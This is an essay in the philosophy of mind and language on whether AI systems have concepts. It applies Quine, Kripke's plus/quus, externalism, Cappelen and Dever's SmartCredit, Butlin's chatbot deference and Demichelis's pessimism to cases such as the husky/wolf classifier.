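Even if a system meets whichever of these requirements one prefers for having a concept, it may still be unclear which concept it has. The husky classifier's "wolf" label followed both snow and light backgrounds, so if it has a concept, that concept could be of either. Testing it on a few photos of pale sand, which is light but isn't snow, would help decide between them. Philosophers have looked for cases in which no such test is available, because these show what a concept depends on besides the things it applies to.

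### Hearts and kidneys

Quine pointed out that "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may have the same extension. If every species with hearts also has kidneys, and vice versa, a system that sorts species by one concept will give the same answers as one that uses the other. With the word rules, more checks could always lower the possible rate of disagreement between two rules. Here the rate is already zero, so even inspecting every species on Earth wouldn't show which concept the system uses.

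Imaginary species can still separate the two concepts. One could describe an animal that has a heart but gets rid of its waste without kidneys, and ask whether the label applies. Experiments on models use counterfactual inputs for the same purpose.

Other pairs of concepts apply to the same things in every possible case. For example, a closed figure with straight sides is triangular (has three angles) if and only if it is trilateral (has three sides). Yet one child may sort figures by counting corners and another by counting sides. They would explain their answers differently, and a smudge over a corner might mislead only one of them. Anyone who thinks the children use different concepts can't base that on extension alone, even if the extension includes every possible figure.

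### Plus and quus

The American philosopher Saul Kripke found a more general problem in Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), he imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 and now has to work out 68 + 57. She answers 125. A sceptic suggests that in the past she used "plus" for a different function, quus:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

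| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 30 and 20 | 50 | 50 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 57 and 1 | 58 | 5 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

Every sum she has done is in the first three rows or resembles one that is. If she meant quus and wants to go on using the word as before, she should now answer 5. Most adults have added numbers above 57, but everyone has a largest number they have added, and the sceptic can raise the threshold above it.

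Kripke agrees that the suggestion is wild, but asks what fact makes it false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the sceptic even lets her remember everything she has ever done and thought. The rule about "zyrpluk" was a problem of evidence, since one more test string would have exposed it, whereas Kripke's sceptic claims that there is nothing to discover.

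She can't settle the question by replying that she learned a general method, such as counting out two piles of stones and then counting them together, because her past counting is finite too, and perhaps by "count" she meant something that gives 5 for large piles. Nor can she settle it by saying that plus is the simpler hypothesis. Simplicity can help someone choose between two hypotheses about a fact, but it doesn't show what the fact is.

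The same problem arises outside arithmetic. A thing is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Everything correctly called green so far is also grue, so past use of "green" fits both concepts.

### What she would have said

An obvious answer is that she meant plus because she was already disposed last year to say 125 if asked. This rules out quus as defined above, but Kripke has two further objections.

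Her dispositions are finite. A person who read one digit per second for 80 years would get through about 2.5 billion digits, so nobody has a disposition to add two numbers with 3 billion digits each. The sceptic can redefine quus to agree with plus for every pair she could add and give 5 for the rest, and her dispositions will fit the new quus as well as they fit plus.

She is also disposed to make mistakes. Suppose she regularly forgets to carry. For 68 + 57 she adds 8 and 7, writes down 5, forgets the 1, adds 6 and 5, and gets 115. Nearly everyone would say she means plus and got the sum wrong. But if she means whatever function matches her dispositions, 115 is the right answer, and she is computing some strange function correctly.

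There are two problems with the reply that a person means the function she would compute if she lived long enough and made no mistakes. Nobody knows what a person with a brain large enough for such numbers would say. And making "no mistakes" means giving the right answers for the function she means, which the account was supposed to identify.

Kripke adds that a disposition is a fact about what she will say, whereas if she means plus, she ought to answer 125. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers disagree about whether meaning involves an "ought". But hardly anyone denies that whatever fixes a word's meaning must separate its correct uses from incorrect ones, and the objections from finitude and error rely only on this.

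### Candidates for the missing fact

Other philosophers have looked for the fact outside the person's head. David Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others because the things that share them really resemble each other. Green things resemble each other, but grue things include green ones from before the date and blue ones from after it. If a word refers to the most natural property that fits its use reasonably well, she means plus, and forgetting to carry is an error. But some concepts are unnatural, such as a tax authority's category of luxury goods, and a classifier may have learned an odd mixture of snow and pale ground. On Lewis's account, it would tend to have the more natural concept, snow, and every label that didn't fit would be a mistake. The account also doesn't help to choose between having a heart and having kidneys, which seem equally natural.

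Theories based on biological function are better at distinguishing properties that always occur together. Hearts thump whenever they pump, but selection favoured them only for pumping. Ruth Millikan and others apply this idea to representations. Roughly, they hold that an internal state represents whatever it had to correspond to to be useful enough for selection to preserve it.

The standard difficulty for this approach is that a history of selection can fit more than one concept. A frog snaps its tongue at flies, but also at any small dark thing that moves. Where frogs evolved, small dark moving things were mostly flies, and flies were food, so selection favoured frogs that caught things fitting all three descriptions. Philosophers still disagree about which of the three the frog represents. Training can leave the same ambiguity. Wolves and snow appeared together in the husky classifier's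 training photos, so "wolf" was the right answer whenever a photo showed either one. The approach also has the awkward implication that a creature that came into existence by chance, with no history of selection or learning, would have no concepts, however well it talked.

Kripke, answering on Wittgenstein's behalf, concedes that no fact about a child alone makes it true that she means plus. People say she means plus when her answers agree with theirs, and this tells others they can rely on her sums. Pettit, in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-following*, finds this too sceptical because it turns "she follows the rule" into a form of praise. He wants to explain how people really do follow rules they can't define, such as the rule for calling something a game or a tool.

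Pettit imagines humanoids, creatures like us who don't yet follow rules, and argues that three ordinary practices would lead them to start. They become sensitive to a pattern, as an animal can through conditioning. Acting together for shared goals makes them aware of the pattern as something they have in common. Teaching and learning from each other leads them to treat a disagreement about a case as a sign that at least one of them has made a mistake, not just given an unusual answer.

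A rule-follower doesn't have to think about the rule each time. Pettit compares habit to a herd that a cowboy lets wander while he stands ready to turn back any animal that strays. Someone who mistakes a pepper for a tomato out of habit will correct herself when she bites into it.

But communities are also finite, and none has ever added numbers with 3 billion digits. When everyone makes the same mistake, there is also no disagreement to reveal it. Many people once counted whales as fish, and a community account has to explain why this was a mistake rather than a correct use of a broader concept that included whales.

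Davidson held that people mean what a charitable interpreter would take them to mean. The interpreter assigns meanings that make the speaker's beliefs mostly true and reasonable. If a woman says "heart" after listening to an animal's chest, the interpreter has good reason to think she means hearts rather than kidneys. But a charitable interpreter can excuse too many mistakes. If the husky classifier's "wolf" is taken to mean "light patch at the bottom of the picture", nearly all its labels come out true.

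Some philosophers, following Timothy Williamson, think an interpreter should maximise the speaker's knowledge instead of her true beliefs. Suppose a fortune teller looks at a client and forms ten beliefs about him, all false, which happen to be true of a man in another town. Maximising true beliefs would make them beliefs about that man. Maximising knowledge avoids this result, because she can't learn anything about him by looking at her client. But it doesn't help show that the husky classifier has the concept of a wolf, because the classifier is better placed to know about pale patches than about wolves.

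A system's internal structure can also be evidence of which concept it has. If an engineer opened a calculator and found an instruction to return 5 for any number above 56, that would be strong evidence for quus. Internal structure also distinguishes the child who counts corners from the one who counts sides. But even a complete description of a mechanism can fit two functions. Suppose an electronic circuit adds two numbers from 0 to 255 and subtracts 256 from any sum above 255. Given 200 and 100, it returns 44. That answer is wrong for a pocket calculator but right for a device meant to go round a cycle of 256 steps, and the two circuits can be identical. Kripke similarly argued that a machine counts as having broken down only relative to what its designer intended.

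### Water and arthritis

The difference between the two circuits lies outside them. Content externalists hold that what many thoughts and words are about also depends partly on things outside the thinker.

In 1975, Hilary Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, exactly like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a different chemical, XYZ. In 1750, before anyone knew the composition of water, a man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth would have been alike inside in every relevant way. (Putnam ignores the water in their bodies.) They would also have described "water" in the same way, as a clear liquid that people drink. Yet the man on Earth would have been talking about H₂O, and his double about XYZ. If the man had travelled to Twin Earth and called a glass of XYZ "water", he would have been wrong, though he could not have discovered this from his senses or his definition.

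Tyler Burge extended the argument in 1979 to words whose use depends on other speakers. In his example, a patient who has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so it can't occur in the thigh. The patient accepts this and asks what is wrong with his thigh.

Burge asks us to imagine the same man, with the same body and history, in a community where doctors also use "arthritis" for certain ailments of the thigh. There, his claim about his thigh may be true. His word, and the belief he expresses with it, concern a different category of illness. He is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how the community uses the word.

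On this account the actual patient has the concept of arthritis and a false belief about the disease. He treats the doctor's remark as news about his illness, and doesn't insist that he was right in his own sense of the word. This counts against the objection that he had a private concept covering joints and thighs, and was wrong only about what the English word means. But there must be some limit, since a man who thought arthritis was a kind of cheese, and accepted the doctor's correction, would hardly have had the concept all along.

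Externalism explains how people can talk about things they couldn't identify. *Can language models like ChatGPT use words meaningfully?*, from the University of Reading, gives the example of molybdenum. Its writer doesn't know what distinguishes molybdenum from other elements but can still use the word to talk about what chemists talk about, plausibly because the writer belongs to a linguistic community that includes the chemists. A parrot that repeats the word can't use it this way.

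### High risk

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2024) apply externalism to AI. They imagine a bank that uses a system called SmartCredit to assess loan applicants. The system outputs "high risk" for one of them. Cappelen and Dever ask what makes this output about the risk that she won't repay her loan, and they don't expect to find the answer by examining the network.

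The network contains only numbers and operations on numbers, and training on other data for another purpose could have produced the same ones. Suppose a second network has the same weights, but its developers trained it to find machines that are likely to break down. As with the two adding circuits, an inspector who saw only the weights couldn't tell which network was about borrowers.

Cappelen and Dever adapt an account that Kripke gave of names and of words for kinds. People introduce a word by connecting it with samples, such as some animals they call tigers, and others then pass it on. The word refers to that kind of animal even if nobody can define it. In SmartCredit's case, the labels in the training data provide the connection:

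1. Developers collect records of borrowers and label some of them "high risk", a phrase that already has a meaning among people.
2. Training connects the network's output with those samples.
3. The output is then about high risk, even for applicants whom the network gets wrong.

If the developers mislabelled a few records, this needn't change what the output is about, just as one odd animal among those first called "tiger" needn't change the word's meaning. The answer is less clear if the labels were systematically wrong. If the developers had labelled everyone in certain districts "high risk", whether or not they repaid, the samples would fit "lives in one of those districts" better than they fit the concept the developers had in mind.

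Cappelen and Dever also discuss a network that detects stop signs. All the pictures that make it output "stop sign" share some property S, presumably a very complicated pattern in the pixels. If the output meant S, the network would never be wrong, because whatever triggers the output has S by definition. This is the same error objection raised against dispositions, and it would apply to people as well, since some equally complicated pattern of light makes a driver see a stop sign.

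The choice affects what the applicant can dispute. If SmartCredit's output means that she is a high risk, she can reply that it is false. If it means only that her file has property S, it is true, and she has to dispute the bank's assumption that people with S don't repay.

Cappelen and Dever hope that if AI systems share our concepts, this will help justify our reliance on them. But on their account, concepts are easy to share. A version of SmartCredit that did no better than a coin toss would be useless to the bank, yet it could still have the bank's concept of high risk, provided its training connected it with the right samples.

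Critics doubt that the output has any such content. In his review of *Making AI Intelligible*, Mahant says the book's essential premise is that AI systems' outputs seem to mean what the same words mean when people produce them. One can accept this and still explain it without attributing a concept to the system. The word "FIRE" next to a light on an alarm means fire because the manufacturer used an English word. Perhaps "high risk" on the bank's screen is the same sort of label.

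Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, go further and argue that the text language models produce has no literal meaning. In their view, words have meaning only if they are used with certain intentions, which language models can't plausibly have. They reject the externalist reply that deference to other speakers can replace those intentions. If they are right, whether Burge's patient meant arthritis depended partly on what he was trying to do with the word, so a system without such intentions can't be in his position.

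Mandelkern and Linzen argued that a language model's words can refer because of the causal history that connects a community's use of a word with a thing. In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag disputes this externalist view, drawing on work about explaining contrasts to argue that a word's history doesn't generally ground its reference. Dryness may explain why one match lights and another doesn't, but being dry isn't enough to make a match light. Similarly, history may explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to XYZ without explaining why it refers to anything.

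Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, takes a middle position. He asks whether language models meet the conditions for using words meaningfully, and thinks philosophers have been wrong to rely on theories of what gives mental states their content. Models may meet the conditions for meaningful use by drawing on an existing language, even if they have no contentful mental states. On this view, SmartCredit's "high risk" could mean high risk, but whether SmartCredit has the concept would remain open.

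An AI system's content may also depend on different kinds of fact than a person's does. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) question whether the conventions of English fix what GPT-3's sentences mean, and whether Davidson's method of interpretation carries over to AI. Davidson's interpreter charitably assumes that a speaker wants and believes roughly what a reasonable person would in the speaker's place. That assumption is safe for a stranger from another country but may not hold for a network.

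### Borrowing a concept through conversation

The philosopher Patrick Butlin, writing when GPT-3 was new, argued that some chatbots could have human concepts but that GPT-3 didn't. His argument draws on both a system's function and the community whose language it uses.

Butlin holds that a system represents whatever it needs information about to do its job. GPT-3's job was to continue a text with likely words, so it needed to represent words. It could answer many trivia questions, but he thinks this is better explained by its tracking which sentences are common. A chatbot that decides whether patients need a doctor has a different job. It succeeds only if it is right about people's skin, fevers and headaches, so it needs to represent these, even though it receives only text. It would also need to combine these representations freely, so that it could handle a swollen ankle as well as a swelling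 on the abdomen.

To share our concept of a rash, the chatbot must also be connected with the way people use the word. Butlin considers several accounts of how people acquire concepts from each other, and argues that each would extend to chatbots. One relies on deference. Suppose the chatbot knows that a tattoo is an ink mark on the skin, and uses the word for a mark that a patient made with a felt-tip pen. If the patient corrects it and it stops using the word that way, it has done what Burge's patient did. Another relies on tracking. If part of the chatbot becomes active when patients report headaches, that part tracks headaches through their reports, much as a birdwatcher with poor hearing can track curlews by listening to her friends.

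One objection is that the chatbot has never had a headache. Butlin replies that people can share a concept even if they understand it incompletely. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, understood English, and it is far from clear that she failed to understand "red".

*Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) gives a reason to doubt the comparison, also drawn from Wittgenstein. A child learns language by interacting with a community and a world that they share. Keller had such a life, and could touch the things her teacher named. A chatbot takes a much smaller part in our shared life. Whether that part is large enough depends on how much of such a life deference requires. Butlin's test requires only that the system be disposed to change its use of a word to follow the experts' use. A chatbot could still fail this test. If it accepted a patient's false claim that tattoos include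 bruises, it would be deferring to the patient and not the experts. If it accepted a correction but went back to its old use of the word in the next conversation, it would be deferring only temporarily.

Butlin's distinction between language models and chatbots is also harder to draw now, because developers commonly take a network trained to predict text and train it further to be useful to users. By his argument, what such a network can represent depends on what the later training rewarded. The network has some claim to a concept of a rash if that training rewarded correct diagnoses, but a weaker claim if it rewarded answers that sounded right to graders.

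### The argument for pessimism

Others have drawn a much less hopeful conclusion from Wittgenstein. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, an article he translated from French in 2026, argues that we can't expect to explain fully why a network gives something a name. He counts himself among the pessimists. The core of his argument runs as follows:

1. A network learns names from examples, as a child does when someone points at things.
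2. Pointing never settles what a name refers to. In Quine's example, a linguist hears someone say "gavagai" as a rabbit goes by, and the word could mean the rabbit, its ears or its position. In the same way, a network may take "wolf" to be the name of the snow.
3. A rule can't settle it either, because a rule needs interpreting, and the interpretation would be another rule.
4. Names therefore get their meaning from use in many situations, which no set of rules captures.
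5. So asking why a network calls one thing a cat and another a dog "seems doomed to failure".

Demichelis supports this with the story that Plato defined man as a featherless biped and Diogenes brought him a plucked rooster. He also argues that developers turned to neural networks because nobody could write down the rules for recognising a cat, so it is odd to demand those rules from the network afterwards.

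The first four steps apply to people as well as networks. Children learn from pointing, and Quine and Wittgenstein were writing about people. If it follows that nobody can explain why a network said "wolf", it also follows that nobody can explain why a zookeeper did. Demichelis accepts much of this. He calls our own use of language a black box and considers our minds just as inscrutable. His pessimism therefore gives no reason to expect less of a network's explanations than of a person's.

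But people do explain such judgements. A zookeeper who says "wolf, because of the long legs and narrow chest" has told her listener what she went by, and the listener can check it, even though she hasn't given a rule that covers every wolf or said how narrow a chest has to be. Wittgenstein himself thought that an explanation only needs to prevent a misunderstanding that would otherwise arise, not every misunderstanding one could imagine. Demichelis shows that no explanation can be complete, which leaves open whether a particular one is true.

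The fifth step also confuses the question of what makes "wolf" the correct name for an animal with the question of what caused the network to output "wolf" this time. The argument about rules concerns the first question. Researchers answer the second without a theory of correctness, by changing the snow or the network's activations and looking at the output. Demichelis accepts that they can estimate how much each pixel or word contributed to the output. But he also claims that it makes no sense to ask why one neuron gives a certain result and how this influences a decision, and his argument about rules doesn't support that claim.

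His main example is also easier than he suggests, because more photos can settle it. A photo of a wolf on grass shows whether a network uses "wolf" for snow, just as covering a rabbit's ears would eliminate one reading of "gavagai". Quine's own alternatives were harder. One was "undetached rabbit part", and nobody can point at a rabbit without also pointing at its undetached parts. Pointing can't rule out a reading like that, so one needs an account of what settles reference.

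### A different concept or a mistake?

A system's definition, its use of a label and the mechanism that produces the label can each fail to match the human concept. Whether such a mismatch shows that the system has a different concept depends on what determines a system's concepts.

| What fixes the concept | Wrong definition, normal use | Right definition, unusual use | Normal definition and use, unusual mechanism |
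|---|---|---|---|
| Natural properties | Mistake | Mistake, unless another natural property fits the use much better | Same concept |
| Function | Mistake | Mistake if selection or training favoured the normal use, different concept if it favoured the unusual one | Same concept if the mechanism has the same job |
| Community practice | Mistake, if the system accepts correction | Mistake, if the system accepts correction | Same concept |
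| A charitable interpreter | Mistake | Different concept, if the use is consistent and another reading makes it mostly true | Same concept, unless the system's reasons also differ |
| Internal structure | Mistake, unless the definition guides the use | Mistake if the mechanism broke down, different concept if it worked as usual | Different concept |

The first column, which is based on Burge's patient, is the least controversial, because nearly every view can treat a wrong definition as a false belief about a shared concept. A language model that states a rule badly but labels examples as people do is therefore unlikely to have a concept of its own.

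The views disagree about models that use a word in an unusual way. If the community's practice determines the concept, a model that defines "haiku" correctly but accepts every poem with eight syllables in the middle line has made a mistake, as long as it accepts correction when someone counts the syllables aloud. A charitable interpreter might say instead that the model's word "haiku" covers 5-8-5 poems and that its definition is wrong. GPT-4o's contradictory answers about "soft" and "out" are easier to judge, because no other meaning of "rhyme" makes sense of both, so even a charitable interpreter has to call one of them a mistake.

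A system's mechanism matters in itself only to someone who thinks that internal structure determines which concepts the system has. Others would say that a child who counts corners and a child who counts sides share the concept of a triangle but recognise triangles in different ways. This view would be good for SmartCredit, since no bank expects a network to assess borrowers the way a loan officer does. But an unusual mechanism is still a problem if it gives the right label only under certain conditions, as when a classifier identified wolves by the snow in the picture.

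The views also disagree about the husky classifier. If the developers' labels fix what its output is about, "wolf" means wolf, and calling a husky in the snow a wolf is a mistake. If a charitable interpreter or the classifier's internal structure fixes it, the output means something like "pale ground", and the classifier was right about the photo but its output has a misleading name. The classifier can't be used to find wolves on either view, but a developer who takes the first will want to retrain it, while one who takes the second could simply rename its output.
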